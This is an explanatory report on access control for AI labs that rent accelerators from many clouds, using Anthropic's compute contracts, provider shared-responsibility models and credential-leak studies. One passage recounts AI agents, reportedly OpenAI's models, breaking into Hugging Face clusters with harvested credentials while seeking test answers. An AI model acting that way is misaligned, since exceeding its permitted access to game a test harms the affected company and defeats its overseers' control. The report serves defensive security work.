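# Securing AI accelerators spread across public clouds, rented bare-metal clusters and a lab's own data centres

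## Why AI labs run on many providers' machines

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia and AMD sell the best-known kind, the GPU (graphics processing unit). Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. Developers need accelerators to train a model, which can occupy many thousands of chips for months, and then to run it for customers, which is called inference. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier labs.

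Some AI labs own few of the accelerators they use and rent the rest from many companies at once. Each company has its own accounts, login system and rules about what a program may do. Access control means deciding which people and programs may use a machine, and enforcing that decision. It is a familiar job on one company's machines, but a lab that rents from ten companies has to do it ten times, with different tools and staff, and a mistake at any one of them could let an intruder in.

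Such an intruder would most want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training starts from roughly random numbers, adjusts them until the model's outputs are good, and saves the result as a set of files. Whoever copies those files can run the model on other hardware without paying for the training, and can try to remove the safeguards that the developer trained in. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. Accelerators need the weights in memory to answer a customer's question, so every site that serves the model holds a copy, and adding a supplier usually adds a place from which someone could steal them.

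### How Anthropic gets its chips

A lab can buy accelerators and put them in its own building. It can also rent them, either from a hyperscaler, one of the largest public cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and, by some counts, Oracle), or from a neocloud, a newer company whose main business is renting out accelerators. Or it can lease the chips from one firm and the building from another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does nearly all of this except the first, and its contracts are unusually well documented because it decided to sell shares to the public. The main source is its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Several amendments followed, up to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. A prospectus is a sales document, but a company can be sued over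 false statements in one, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a press release.

Anthropic relies mainly on renting. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

The table gives the largest contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the sums for the three hyperscalers from the amendment of 2 November. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the SpaceXAI terms. The Broadcom sum is older and comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus, which Reuters saw in September and described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

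| Supplier | Commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | on a breach, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
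| Broadcom (leased equipment) | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases | only on a default |
| SpaceXAI (Nvidia chips) | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses their machines, and if it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. By contrast, either side can end Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, at three months' notice, even though SpaceXAI is one of Anthropic's very largest suppliers. Zinner puts the bill for those contracts at about $3.1 billion a month, or some $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Sean spreads the three hyperscaler minimums evenly over their terms and gets about $34 billion a year for the three companies together, though actual spending may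 well be higher.

AI labs also rent capacity from neoclouds. Anthropic signed a six-year, $45 billion contract with Nscale, a London company, for capacity at a site in West Virginia, a source told AFP in eNCA's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026). The deal in that headline is with Lambda, an American neocloud, for capacity at a data centre in Nueces County, Texas. The data centre's developer is Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). Lambda is to install Nvidia chips in Hut 8's building, which will draw roughly 350 megawatts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026). A single supply contract can therefore put staff from three or more companies near the same rack.

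### Why one supplier is not enough

AI labs use many providers mainly because no single supplier has enough computing capacity. Anthropic writes in its prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", and that it has underestimated its own needs. A company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to say that demand exceeds supply, but Anthropic's behaviour fits that description. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for capacity after demand for two products, Claude Code and Cowork, took the company by surprise.

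The price Anthropic paid is even stronger evidence that its existing suppliers had no cheaper machines available. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, about half of its spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter. It admits that this capacity cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this purchase and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss.

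Long lead times make the shortage worse. Anthropic has to order computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, so it has to guess its demand that far ahead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told a conference in December 2025 that customers go to competitors if the company has too little capacity, and that it can't pay its bills if it has too much. Amodei said that Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth case, near the tenth percentile of what it expects. This is a prudent way to stay solvent, but a company that buys for the tenth-percentile case will come up short in most other cases. It will then have to take whatever capacity is free from any supplier, and adding new suppliers in a hurry makes it harder to set up access control well.

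The mismatch between bills and income is another reason to use several providers. Anthropic's compute payments are largely fixed, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* on the day of the filing. Contracts that Anthropic can end early, such as the one with SpaceXAI, are useful to it for that reason alone.

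Bargaining power is a further motive, though perhaps a weaker one than it looks. Anthropic has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which jobs run on which chips at which provider, across Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, relays the company's view that this layer keeps costs down and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. The layer took years to build, partly because a program tuned for one family of chips doesn't automatically run well on another. A customer who can move work elsewhere negotiates from a better position. But Anthropic has already promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276 billion regardless of use, so its leverage applies to future contracts rather than those it has signed.

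The variety of chips is one reason to have several suppliers. Trainium comes from Amazon, and TPUs come mostly from Google or through Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google develop them. According to the KSL report, AMD has agreed to supply capacity that Anthropic expects to be worth over $20 billion, and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. A lab that wants the cheapest suitable chip for each job has to run jobs wherever those chips are, and its placement software needs permission to start jobs in all of those places. That permission makes the software one of the most powerful identities in the company.

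Finally, Anthropic's suppliers Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop models that compete with Claude. Forlini quotes the prospectus's warning that the three could "prioritize their own compute needs" in a shortage, and could learn about Anthropic's business from how it uses their machines. They also invest in Anthropic and sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) notes that customers who bought Claude through cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under a March agreement and offers up to $20 billion more on conditions, while a further $15 billion from Amazon becomes available in steps as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic therefore can't treat the hyperscalers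 as enemies, but it would be unwise to depend on only one of them.

Two suppliers are easier to secure than ten, and every extra login system is another thing to get wrong, so a lab that can use fewer suppliers should probably do so. Anthropic doesn't seem to have had that choice. Google's minimum, the largest of the three, is about 13% of everything Anthropic has signed for.

### The plan to lease whole halls

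Since 2026 Anthropic has also been leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated data centres that other companies run for it, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. The strategy, according to the prospectus as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Anthropic secures the building first, because buildings and power take longest, and installs whichever chips look best when it is ready. The first such site began operating in 2026, and the prospectus names Fluidstack, a data centre company, as a provider of development and operations.

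In Forlini's account, Anthropic's partners find the land, power and facilities for Direct and manage the sites day to day, while Anthropic pays rent of $125.2 billion over a five-year lease, before interest. Anthropic shares the machines with no other customer, but another company's employees still have physical access to them. Press accounts often describe this as Anthropic building its own data centres, which is misleading about who has access. Anthropic expects Direct to make up a growing share of its computing.

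Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and building contracts run for 20. The same data hall will house several generations of chips over time, so the system that controls access to them should not depend on one maker's hardware.

### What the published totals count

Reported figures for what Anthropic has promised to spend vary widely, mostly because people counted different things at different times.

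The $518 billion in the KSL report is the sum of the amounts it lists for six partners in a draft prospectus: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI (the earlier name of SpaceXAI) and AMD. The first four make up the 80% that Anthropic said it could not cancel or must pay regardless of use. Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of contracts with $125 billion to $150 billion for extra TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Forlini dates the $417 billion to a deal of 31 December 2025, which can't be right, because Global Data Center Hub, reading the same prospectus, finds only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of that year. The $417 billion is more likely the total of many agreements.

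Anthropic left the total of its purchase and lease commitments blank in its October prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put it at roughly $800 billion. Adding the purchase commitments at 30 June ($265.6 billion), the leases that had not yet started ($321.4 billion) and later obligations (about $245 billion) gives a similar figure, though Global Data Center Hub warns that these measures overlap. On 2 November Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

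The latest total is $900.9 billion, from the amendment of 10 November. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and almost all the rest lies between 2031 and 2045. The firm commitment is smaller than the total. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) pointed out that about $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion belonged to contracts that someone could still end or that depended on conditions not yet met. Possible spending is larger than the total because Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out the extra TPU capacity.

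### OpenAI, and the labs that own their machines

OpenAI went through the same change earlier. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. By that November OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and $38 billion of Amazon's, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion. In the same round of agreements, Microsoft gave up its right to be asked first when OpenAI wanted more computing. OpenAI is also behind Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan. According to the KSL report, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX are expected to share the cost. Two labs with different histories and backers have ended up in much the same position, which suggests that the chip market explains the change more than either company's preferences do.

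Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, by contrast, own machines. Google designs the TPU, runs it in its own data centres and has enough to sell capacity to a competitor. SpaceXAI owns the Nvidia GPUs that it rents to Anthropic. Meta was reportedly discussing a $10 billion data centre lease with Anthropic in July (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal*, 2026). A developer that owns its machines can in principle use one identity system for everything from building access to running jobs, because everyone works for the same employer. This advantage shrinks once the owner lets in outside tenants.

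Companies that own data centres still rent capacity from others. In September 2025 the neocloud CoreWeave disclosed an order from Meta worth up to $14.2 billion. Microsoft also rents GPUs from other companies, and told investors in late October 2026 that some of them were arriving later than planned, as Sean reports. A lab with a Microsoft contract may therefore be delayed by a company it has never dealt with.

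### Suppliers come and go

In August 2026 Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a cloud company launched about a week earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, treated the deal as almost routine for a company that buys capacity nearly everywhere it can. It is not routine for a security engineer, because a firm that new can't have a record of passing audits or handling incidents well. The lab therefore has to decide for itself what to require of the firm before sending it any model weights.

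A lab may also gain the right to leave a provider, as Anthropic's contract with Lambda shows. News of the contract came out at the end of August. In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it could cancel the contract, by then put at $34.9 billion, because Lambda had not finished the data centre within the agreed time. Sina Finance's *Anthropic 新增约 100 亿美元微软、谷歌云算力采* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no present intention of cancelling. In the same document, Anthropic disclosed about $10 billion of additional purchases from Microsoft and Google through 2033. *Anthropic zahlt Microsoft und Google 10 Mrd. Dollar mehr für Cloud* (Seyfferth, 2026) also reports the right to cancel and the additional purchases. Neither report links the purchases to Lambda's delay.

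A lab's list of environments changes from quarter to quarter. Adding one requires new accounts, keys and network links, and probably a new copy of the weights. When the lab stops using a supplier, it has to find and remove all of these from machines that the supplier may rent to somebody else the following week. An access model that takes a year of custom work per supplier could not keep up with these changes.

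### Five kinds of environment

The contracts leave a lab with five kinds of place in which its programs run.

In a public cloud, the lab rents computing capacity from a hyperscaler by the hour or on a long contract. It mostly gets virtual machines, which are slices of a physical server that behave like whole computers, along with storage and other ready-made services. The lab works within the provider's mature system for accounts and permissions.

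A managed GPU cloud offers a narrower service. The provider, usually a neocloud, supplies a working cluster with accelerators, a fast network between them, and a scheduler (commonly Kubernetes or Slurm) that assigns jobs to machines. The provider's staff maintain the cluster, while the lab's staff submit jobs to it.

Rented bare metal means whole physical servers, with no virtualisation layer from the provider between the lab and the hardware. Labs like it because it is fast and they can install what they want. However, the lab has to supply its own login system, logs and nearly everything else that a public cloud would have provided. Many neoclouds sell both bare metal and managed services, so you can't tell which a lab has from the supplier's name alone.

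In the Anthropic Direct arrangement, a partner runs a leased hall. The room or building is dedicated, the leased chips serve one customer, and the technicians on site work for another company. At its own site, the lab owns or leases the machines and employs the people who look after them. This is normal at Google but still rare at Anthropic.

These categories can overlap. Under the Lambda contract in Texas, Anthropic would buy a cloud service from Lambda, which would itself lease the hall from Hut 8. The important questions in each case are who can reach the machine, physically or over the network, and how far down the stack their control goes.

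### How a machine decides whom to let in

All five environments use the same few ideas to decide who gets in, though they differ in almost every detail of how.

A credential is anything that a person or program presents to prove an identity. The simplest is a password, a secret that both sides can check, and anyone who learns it can pose as its owner. Cryptographic keys are safer because the owner never sends the private key to anyone. The machine holds the matching public key. At login, the machine sends a fresh random number, the owner signs it with the private key, and the machine checks the signature with the public key. A certificate is a public key and a name, signed together by an issuer, so that a machine that trusts the issuer can accept someone it has no record of. A token is a signed statement that a program sends with its requests, and most tokens work for anyone who has them.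 The harm a stolen credential can do depends on how long it stays valid and what it gives access to.

An identity provider is a service that checks users' identities on behalf of many systems. Without one, every cluster keeps its own list of users, and when an employee leaves, someone has to remember to remove them from each list. An engineer proves her identity once to the provider, perhaps with a password and a small hardware key. The provider then issues a signed token that contains her name, the system it is meant for and its expiry time. The cluster checks the signature and those fields, then lets her in without seeing her password. But every system that trusts the provider will accept whatever it signs, so an attacker who takes over the provider can impersonate any user on those systems.

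Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. The signature, token and expiry check described in the last two paragraphs are all part of it. Programs must authenticate as well as people, and they make most of the requests at a lab. A training job that requests its next batch of data from a storage service, for example, needs its own credential because no human is there to type a password.

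Authorization is the decision about what the identified party may do. The machine, or a service it consults, checks the request against a set of rules. These might let an engineer start jobs on one cluster, let a job read certain files, and forbid anyone to export the weights without a second person's approval. Authentication and authorization can fail separately. A thief with a stolen key defeats authentication, and however good the rules are, the machine will then give the thief the key owner's permissions. Authorization fails if the rule that lets an engineer debug a job also lets her read every file the job can, because she can then log in with her own credentials and steal the weights.

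## Where access control breaks apart

A permission granted in one of a lab's environments usually has no effect in the others. A lab that wants a single access model should first list its existing accounts, keys and permissions. If it starts by making changes, it will break jobs that depend on forgotten keys and miss accounts that nobody remembers.

### Mapping who controls each layer

The lab starts the map by listing where its programs run. For each place, it records who controls each layer of the machines.

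The lowest layer is the building, where anyone with a door pass can pull out a disk. Each server has a management controller, a small separate computer on its board that can power the server on, reinstall its operating system and change its firmware. The firmware, which is software stored in the server's chips, runs first and starts the host system, which is the operating system and any software that splits the server into virtual machines. A high-speed network, often InfiniBand, joins the accelerators. The layers above the network are the job scheduler, the storage and the model weights kept in it.

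Whoever controls a lower layer usually controls the layers above it. Someone who can reinstall the host system can change who may log in, and can normally read what the jobs on it hold in memory. So a lab with excellent scheduler rules can still depend on whoever has the password to the management controller.

The table shows the usual division of control in the five kinds of environment.

| Layer | Public cloud | Managed GPU cloud | Rented bare metal | Leased hall | Own site |
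|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | provider | provider or its landlord | provider or its landlord | partner | lab |
| Management controller | provider | provider | provider, sometimes with the lab | partner or lab | lab |
| Firmware | provider | provider | provider, sometimes the lab | partner or lab | lab |
| Host system | provider; lab inside its virtual machines | mostly provider | lab | lab | lab |
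| High-speed network | provider | provider | usually provider | partner or lab | lab |
| Job scheduler | lab, or provider as a service | provider runs it; lab sets permissions | lab | lab | lab |
| Storage | provider runs it; lab sets permissions | provider runs it; lab sets permissions | provider or lab | lab | lab |
| Weights | lab | lab | lab | lab | lab |

The managed-cloud column follows the documentation of two neoclouds, Crusoe and CoreWeave. Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Crusoe responsible for the data centre, the hardware, the InfiniBand network and the Kubernetes control plane, while the customer chooses the Kubernetes version and when to upgrade. CoreWeave runs the storage systems, but customers are responsible for the data they store there. CoreWeave says its employees access that data only for critical operations. Its customers also write the network policies inside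 their own clusters, so a careless customer can leave its own jobs open to each other. For public clouds, CU Cloud Foundations' *Shared Responsibility Model*, a university guide to Amazon's cloud, describes the same basic split, in which Amazon manages the infrastructure and customers manage their use of it. The leased-hall column is more of a guess because those contracts are mostly confidential, so a lab should fill it in from its own contracts.

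The bottom row covers only file permissions, which the lab controls in every column. In the first three columns, another company controls several layers beneath those permissions.

Bare metal gives a lab more control, but with weaker isolation between jobs and the host. Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility model*, which covers Google hardware installed on a customer's premises, warns that there is no strong boundary between a job and the host system on a bare-metal machine. Google therefore assumes that jobs can reach the host. A lab that runs its own bare metal should assume the same until it has built a boundary, because one careless or hostile job could otherwise change the settings that protect all the others.

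Documents describe who is supposed to control a layer, but others may be able to reach it, so the map needs separate columns for documented control and actual access. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters from 25 GPU clouds between April and July 2026. Working with an ordinary customer's access, the testers found that some providers had management-controller networks open to customers, InfiniBand networks without the right security keys, storage servers that didn't enforce permissions properly, and monitoring dashboards that showed far too much. In the worst case, they used one customer account to run programs in another customer's environment, though they owned both accounts. The exposed information belonged to banks, universities, AI labs and, in one case, a national intelligence agency.

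SemiAnalysis, the research firm that ran the tests, sells analysis of this market and benefits from attention. But it told the providers what it had found, and they either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers check one. The faults were also mostly ordinary, and some had been publicly described more than three years earlier. Nanos and colleagues add that frontier labs tend to rent bare metal and give the provider's staff read-only access, which makes sense if a lab can't rely on a provider to isolate customers from one another.

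A map drawn from contracts will also miss machines that the organisation never contracted for. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, disclosed that one of its researchers had been running AI agents on a personally rented cloud machine, which held a METR key for using a developer's public models. A fault in the researcher's application switched off its login check, and a thief took the key and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR had received the credits free, so it had no bill to check, and it could not set a spending limit on the key. Its large evaluations also made heavy use look normal. The researcher had no access to sensitive models, and METR found no sign that the thief got any further, so the separation between its projects seems to have worked. But METR's central login system could not protect a key copied onto a machine outside it. METR has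 since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on other people's infrastructure.

For every layer that the lab can configure, the map should list the accounts, the person or team who can explain why each one exists, where the credentials are stored, when they expire and where the logs go. The lab can get much of this by exporting settings with read-only permission, comparing the accounts with its staff list and watching which keys are in use. Unused keys are good ones to ask about first, but they aren't always safe to delete, since some jobs run only once a quarter.

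### What the three large clouds can express

Amazon Web Services (AWS) controls access through roles, which are identities with their own permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. One policy lists who may take on the role, and others list the actions it allows on particular resources, such as reading files in one storage bucket. When a person or program takes on the role, AWS issues a credential that lasts between 15 minutes and 12 hours.

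AWS policies are precise, and AWS can accept people and programs from outside identity systems. But its policies cover only AWS actions on AWS resources, so they can't let an engineer start a job on a rented cluster outside AWS. A policy that lets someone log in to a virtual machine also doesn't control which files they open there. AWS still offers user accounts with access keys that work until somebody disables them. Programs outside AWS often use these keys because they are quick to set up.

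In Google Cloud, a role is a named set of permissions that an administrator grants to an identity for one resource, a project or the whole organisation. Programs use service accounts, which are identities that don't belong to any individual. A program running inside Google Cloud automatically gets short-lived tokens for its service account. A program running outside it may use a downloaded key file, which by default never expires. Google now blocks new organisations from creating these files by default, but older organisations may still have many. If five engineers share one file, the logs record all five under the service account's name.

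Microsoft has separate roles for Entra ID, its identity provider, and Azure, its cloud. Entra roles cover the management of users and applications, while Azure roles cover machines and storage. An Azure role can apply to anything from a large group of accounts to a single resource. Someone with Entra's highest role, Global Administrator, has no automatic access to Azure resources but can give themselves the right to assign Azure roles. A reviewer who checks only Azure role assignments will therefore miss some people who can give themselves access to Azure resources.

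A lab could use Microsoft Entra as its shared identity provider, because many outside systems accept Entra identities. But Azure's roles would apply only to resources that Azure manages, so every other environment would need its own rules about what an Entra user may do there.

### What the clusters can express

In Kubernetes, the most common scheduler in managed GPU clouds, each permission rule allows an action, such as "create" or "read", on a type of object. A rule applies either to the whole cluster or to one namespace, which is a named section of the cluster. Rules can only add permissions, so an administrator can't grant a broad right and then write an exception. Kubernetes keeps no list of human users. It accepts the name in any certificate or token from an issuer it trusts, so the same engineer can easily have different names on two clusters.

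A more serious limit is that anyone allowed to start programs in a namespace can generally give them any credential stored there. The built-in roles therefore can't let someone run a job without also letting them use the passwords and keys in its namespace. An administrator can add admission controls, which inspect each request before the cluster accepts it, but has to set them up on every cluster.

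Slurm, a scheduler from scientific computing, relies on Unix accounts. Unix identifies each user by a number, and a Slurm job runs under the number of the person who submitted it. To verify a number sent from another machine, many clusters use a tool called MUNGE, which puts the number in a message protected by a secret key. Every machine in the cluster has the same key, so anyone with full control of one machine can read the key and pose as any other user to the rest of the cluster.

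Slurm's own permissions mainly exist to divide machines fairly. They can limit which machines a team uses and how many GPUs it gets, but they can't restrict a set of weights to certain jobs. That restriction has to come from file permissions, which usually depend on the same user numbers that Slurm uses. Suppose number 1042 belongs to one engineer on the first cluster and to another on the second. If the lab connects both clusters to the same file storage, each engineer may be able to open the other's files.

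People normally log in to bare-metal servers over SSH, a protocol for controlling a machine remotely. Each account on a server has a list of public keys, and anyone with a matching private key can log in as that account. The list contains no verified names. A key stays valid until somebody removes it from every server, unless the lab has set an expiry date or uses SSH certificates.

Some providers hand over these keys informally. In AI Engineering Podcast's *GPU Clouds, Aggregators, and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026), Hugo Shi, a co-founder of Saturn Cloud, describes "concierge" clouds where the customer wires money and receives SSH keys and network addresses by e-mail. If the e-mail contains the private keys, both companies' mail systems hold copies. Shi adds that the most basic of these clouds have no private networks, which leaves every rented machine exposed to the internet.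 Saturn Cloud sells software that fills such gaps, so Shi has a reason to point them out, but a customer can easily check both claims.

Management controllers have the crudest access control. They typically offer a few fixed levels, such as administrator, operator and read-only, which are too coarse for a rule such as "this technician may restart these 40 servers until six o'clock". They use local passwords, and although many can check users against a central list, a local password often remains for emergencies. A team with thousands of servers may be tempted to reuse that password. The controller keeps its own log if logging is switched on, but the host system's logs don't show who used the controller. This is one reason attackers value these controllers so highly.

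### What goes wrong between the systems

Suppose an engineer called Maria needs access to all of these systems. She has a user name in the identity provider, a numeric user ID on the Slurm cluster and a public key on each bare-metal server. She also knows the shared "admin" password for the management controllers. A company directory may well list only the user name, so whoever revokes her access could easily miss the rest.

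Maria's actions are also hard to trace. The file server records user 1042, the Google log records a service account, and the management controller records "admin". An investigator who wants to know whether Maria copied some weights has to match these records by hand, using times and network addresses, and can't tell who used a password that ten people share. *Identity Control Plane* (Avirneni, 2025) describes much the same division between the identities of people, programs and automated processes, and argues that most systems can't reliably trace an access back to whoever started it. The paper proposes a remedy but doesn't build a prototype, so its evidence that the problem exists is stronger than its evidence that the remedy would work.

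Permissions with similar names can grant different access on different platforms, which is easy to miss. AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy lets a person read files in storage. Azure's Reader role lets them see that the storage exists but not open the files in it. The basic "view" role in Kubernetes hides stored secrets. If a lab gives its auditors "read-only access everywhere", they could be unable to open files in Azure but able to copy the weights out of AWS, unless a separate encryption key or another rule stops them.

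Long-lived keys spread because they solve an everyday problem. A training job on a rented cluster needs data from an AWS bucket, but AWS doesn't recognise the cluster's identities. An engineer creates an AWS access key and stores it on the cluster, and the job runs. Six months later there are copies on two more clusters and in somebody's home directory, and an attacker who gets any one of them can read the bucket.

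Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion at the company, which hosts models and datasets. The intruder took over a data-processing machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials from it, and used them to enter several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was a group of AI agents, and OpenAI later announced that they were its own models, looking for the answers to a test. Nanos and colleagues note that the affected cluster had no admission rule against programs with excessive privileges. An agent that can try thousands of actions in a weekend will probably find an exposed credential sooner than a human would, so exposed credentials are more dangerous than they used to be.

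The labs know about these problems. OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a team that protects model weights "across multiple cloud environments". The person hired would replace broad standing privilege (powerful permissions that stay in force even when nobody is using them) and give agents and programs access with "no credential sharing". An advertisement lists ambitions and may overstate the work still to do, but OpenAI probably would not be hiring for this work if it were already finished.

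The difficulty isn't specific to AI. *Multi-Cloud Architecture Challenges* (Iorga, Goren and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists 23 problem areas for organisations that combine several clouds. It names identity and access management, along with logging, among the five where the gaps between providers are most acute. The list comes from members of a working group, so it reflects what practitioners find hard but doesn't measure how often things go wrong.

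### Leaked credentials at AI companies

Programmers sometimes accidentally leave working keys in code they publish on GitHub. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from November 2025, examined the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms, except the few with no presence on GitHub. It found verified leaks at 65% of them. Some were in places that ordinary scans miss, such as deleted copies of projects and employees' personal code. One leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, and because Hugging Face stores model files, that may well have included the weights.

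Wiz sells security software and looked unusually hard for leaks. A verified leak also doesn't mean that anyone abused it. Still, almost half of Wiz's warnings to the companies reached no one or got no reply.

At xAI, now SpaceXAI, a leaked key kept working after an employee was warned about it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the employee had published a key with access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, some apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that looks for such leaks, alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. It let people send the models questions, which is less serious than letting them copy the weights, but two months is a long time to leave a known leak open. That July, KrebsOnSecurity reported that a US government employee had published another key, which gave access to more than four dozen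 xAI models.

AI coding agents can now leak credentials, as people do. In November 2026 the neocloud Together AI told customers of its model service, in *Security event* (2026), that some of the prompts they had sent in June and July had leaked. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, an AI coding agent had put a credential into the company's public code. The credential gave access to a private store of prompts that Together AI had kept for testing. The company's scanner detected the leak and staff withdrew the change, but somebody had already downloaded the prompts. Together AI has since moved towards credentials that expire quickly or give less access, and it now checks every proposed code change for secrets. The change to credentials seems more important, because a scanner has to catch each leak before someone uses the credential,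 while an expired credential is useless to whoever finds it.

Many leaked keys keep working for years. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) searched a collection of 224 million public code projects from August 2025 and tested the credentials it found in July 2026. The 543,699 that still worked had been public for a median of 784 days. Google Cloud service accounts were the largest group, at 69,041, as one would expect if their downloaded key files never expire. These figures cover public code of every kind, most of it unrelated to AI labs, and Truffle Security, like Wiz, sells a scanner.

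It is less clear whether programmers are becoming more careless. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code during 2025, 34% more than the year before. But the number of code changes grew by 43%, so there were slightly fewer leaks per change. Truffle Security counted working credentials per file and found the highest rate yet in the first seven months of 2025. The two companies measured different things, but a lab should expect leaks either way.

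### An invented lab and the people who leave it

Small errors add up quickly across many accounts. Larkfield, an imaginary lab, has 600 employees and five environments: a public cloud, a managed GPU cloud running Kubernetes, a rented bare-metal cluster running Slurm, a leased hall and a small site of its own. If each employee has an account in each of three environments, and the environments don't share a login system, Larkfield has 1,800 accounts for people alone.

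Assume also that 60 people leave in a year and that administrators miss 2% of the accounts they should remove. These are illustrative round numbers, and a real lab should use its own. Administrators have 60 × 3 = 180 accounts to remove and miss 180 × 0.02 = 3.6 of them on average. If each removal succeeds or fails independently, the chance that they get all 180 right is 0.98¹⁸⁰, or about 2.6%. The chance that at least one former employee keeps a working account is therefore about 97%.

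Missed accounts may well come in groups. For example, if nobody tells the administrators that a contractor has left, all three of that contractor's accounts could stay active. If every miss happened this way, the chance of at least one account being left active would fall to about 70%, but the average number left active would still be 3.6.

Telling the administrators to be more careful won't help much. For Larkfield to have a 95% chance of a year without a miss, they could overlook only about one account in 3,500. Giving everyone one account instead of three would cut the average number of missed accounts to 1.2 a year, but with a 2% miss rate there would still be a 70% chance of missing at least one. Larkfield needs fewer accounts, but it also needs automatic removal and credentials that stop working even when removal fails.

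The calculation also understates Larkfield's risk, because it leaves out the keys that the 60 leavers created for programs or copied to other machines. Those keys can keep working after all 180 accounts are gone.

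## Setting the level of protection and choosing a design

A lab can't protect every file on every machine against every attacker. Before it chooses an access design, it has to decide what to protect, and from whom, and how much speed and money it will give up to do so.

### Assets and attackers

A lab needs to protect its model weights, including the checkpoints it saves during training. A checkpoint is a copy of the unfinished weights that lets a long training job resume after a machine fails. A checkpoint from late in training is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, and a lab may have dozens of them. The lab also needs to protect its training methods, its customers' data and the systems that control access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends strong access controls on checkpoint storage and puts the network that reaches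 the management controllers in the most sensitive class. That ranking makes sense because anyone who controls that network can reinstall the machines that read the weights.

Someone who can write to a checkpoint can corrupt the model without stealing it, and someone who can stop the login system can leave thousands of accelerators idle. So for each asset, the lab should ask separately who may read it, who may change it and who could put it out of use. Weights that the lab has published, for instance, need no secrecy, but their users still need to know that nobody has altered them.

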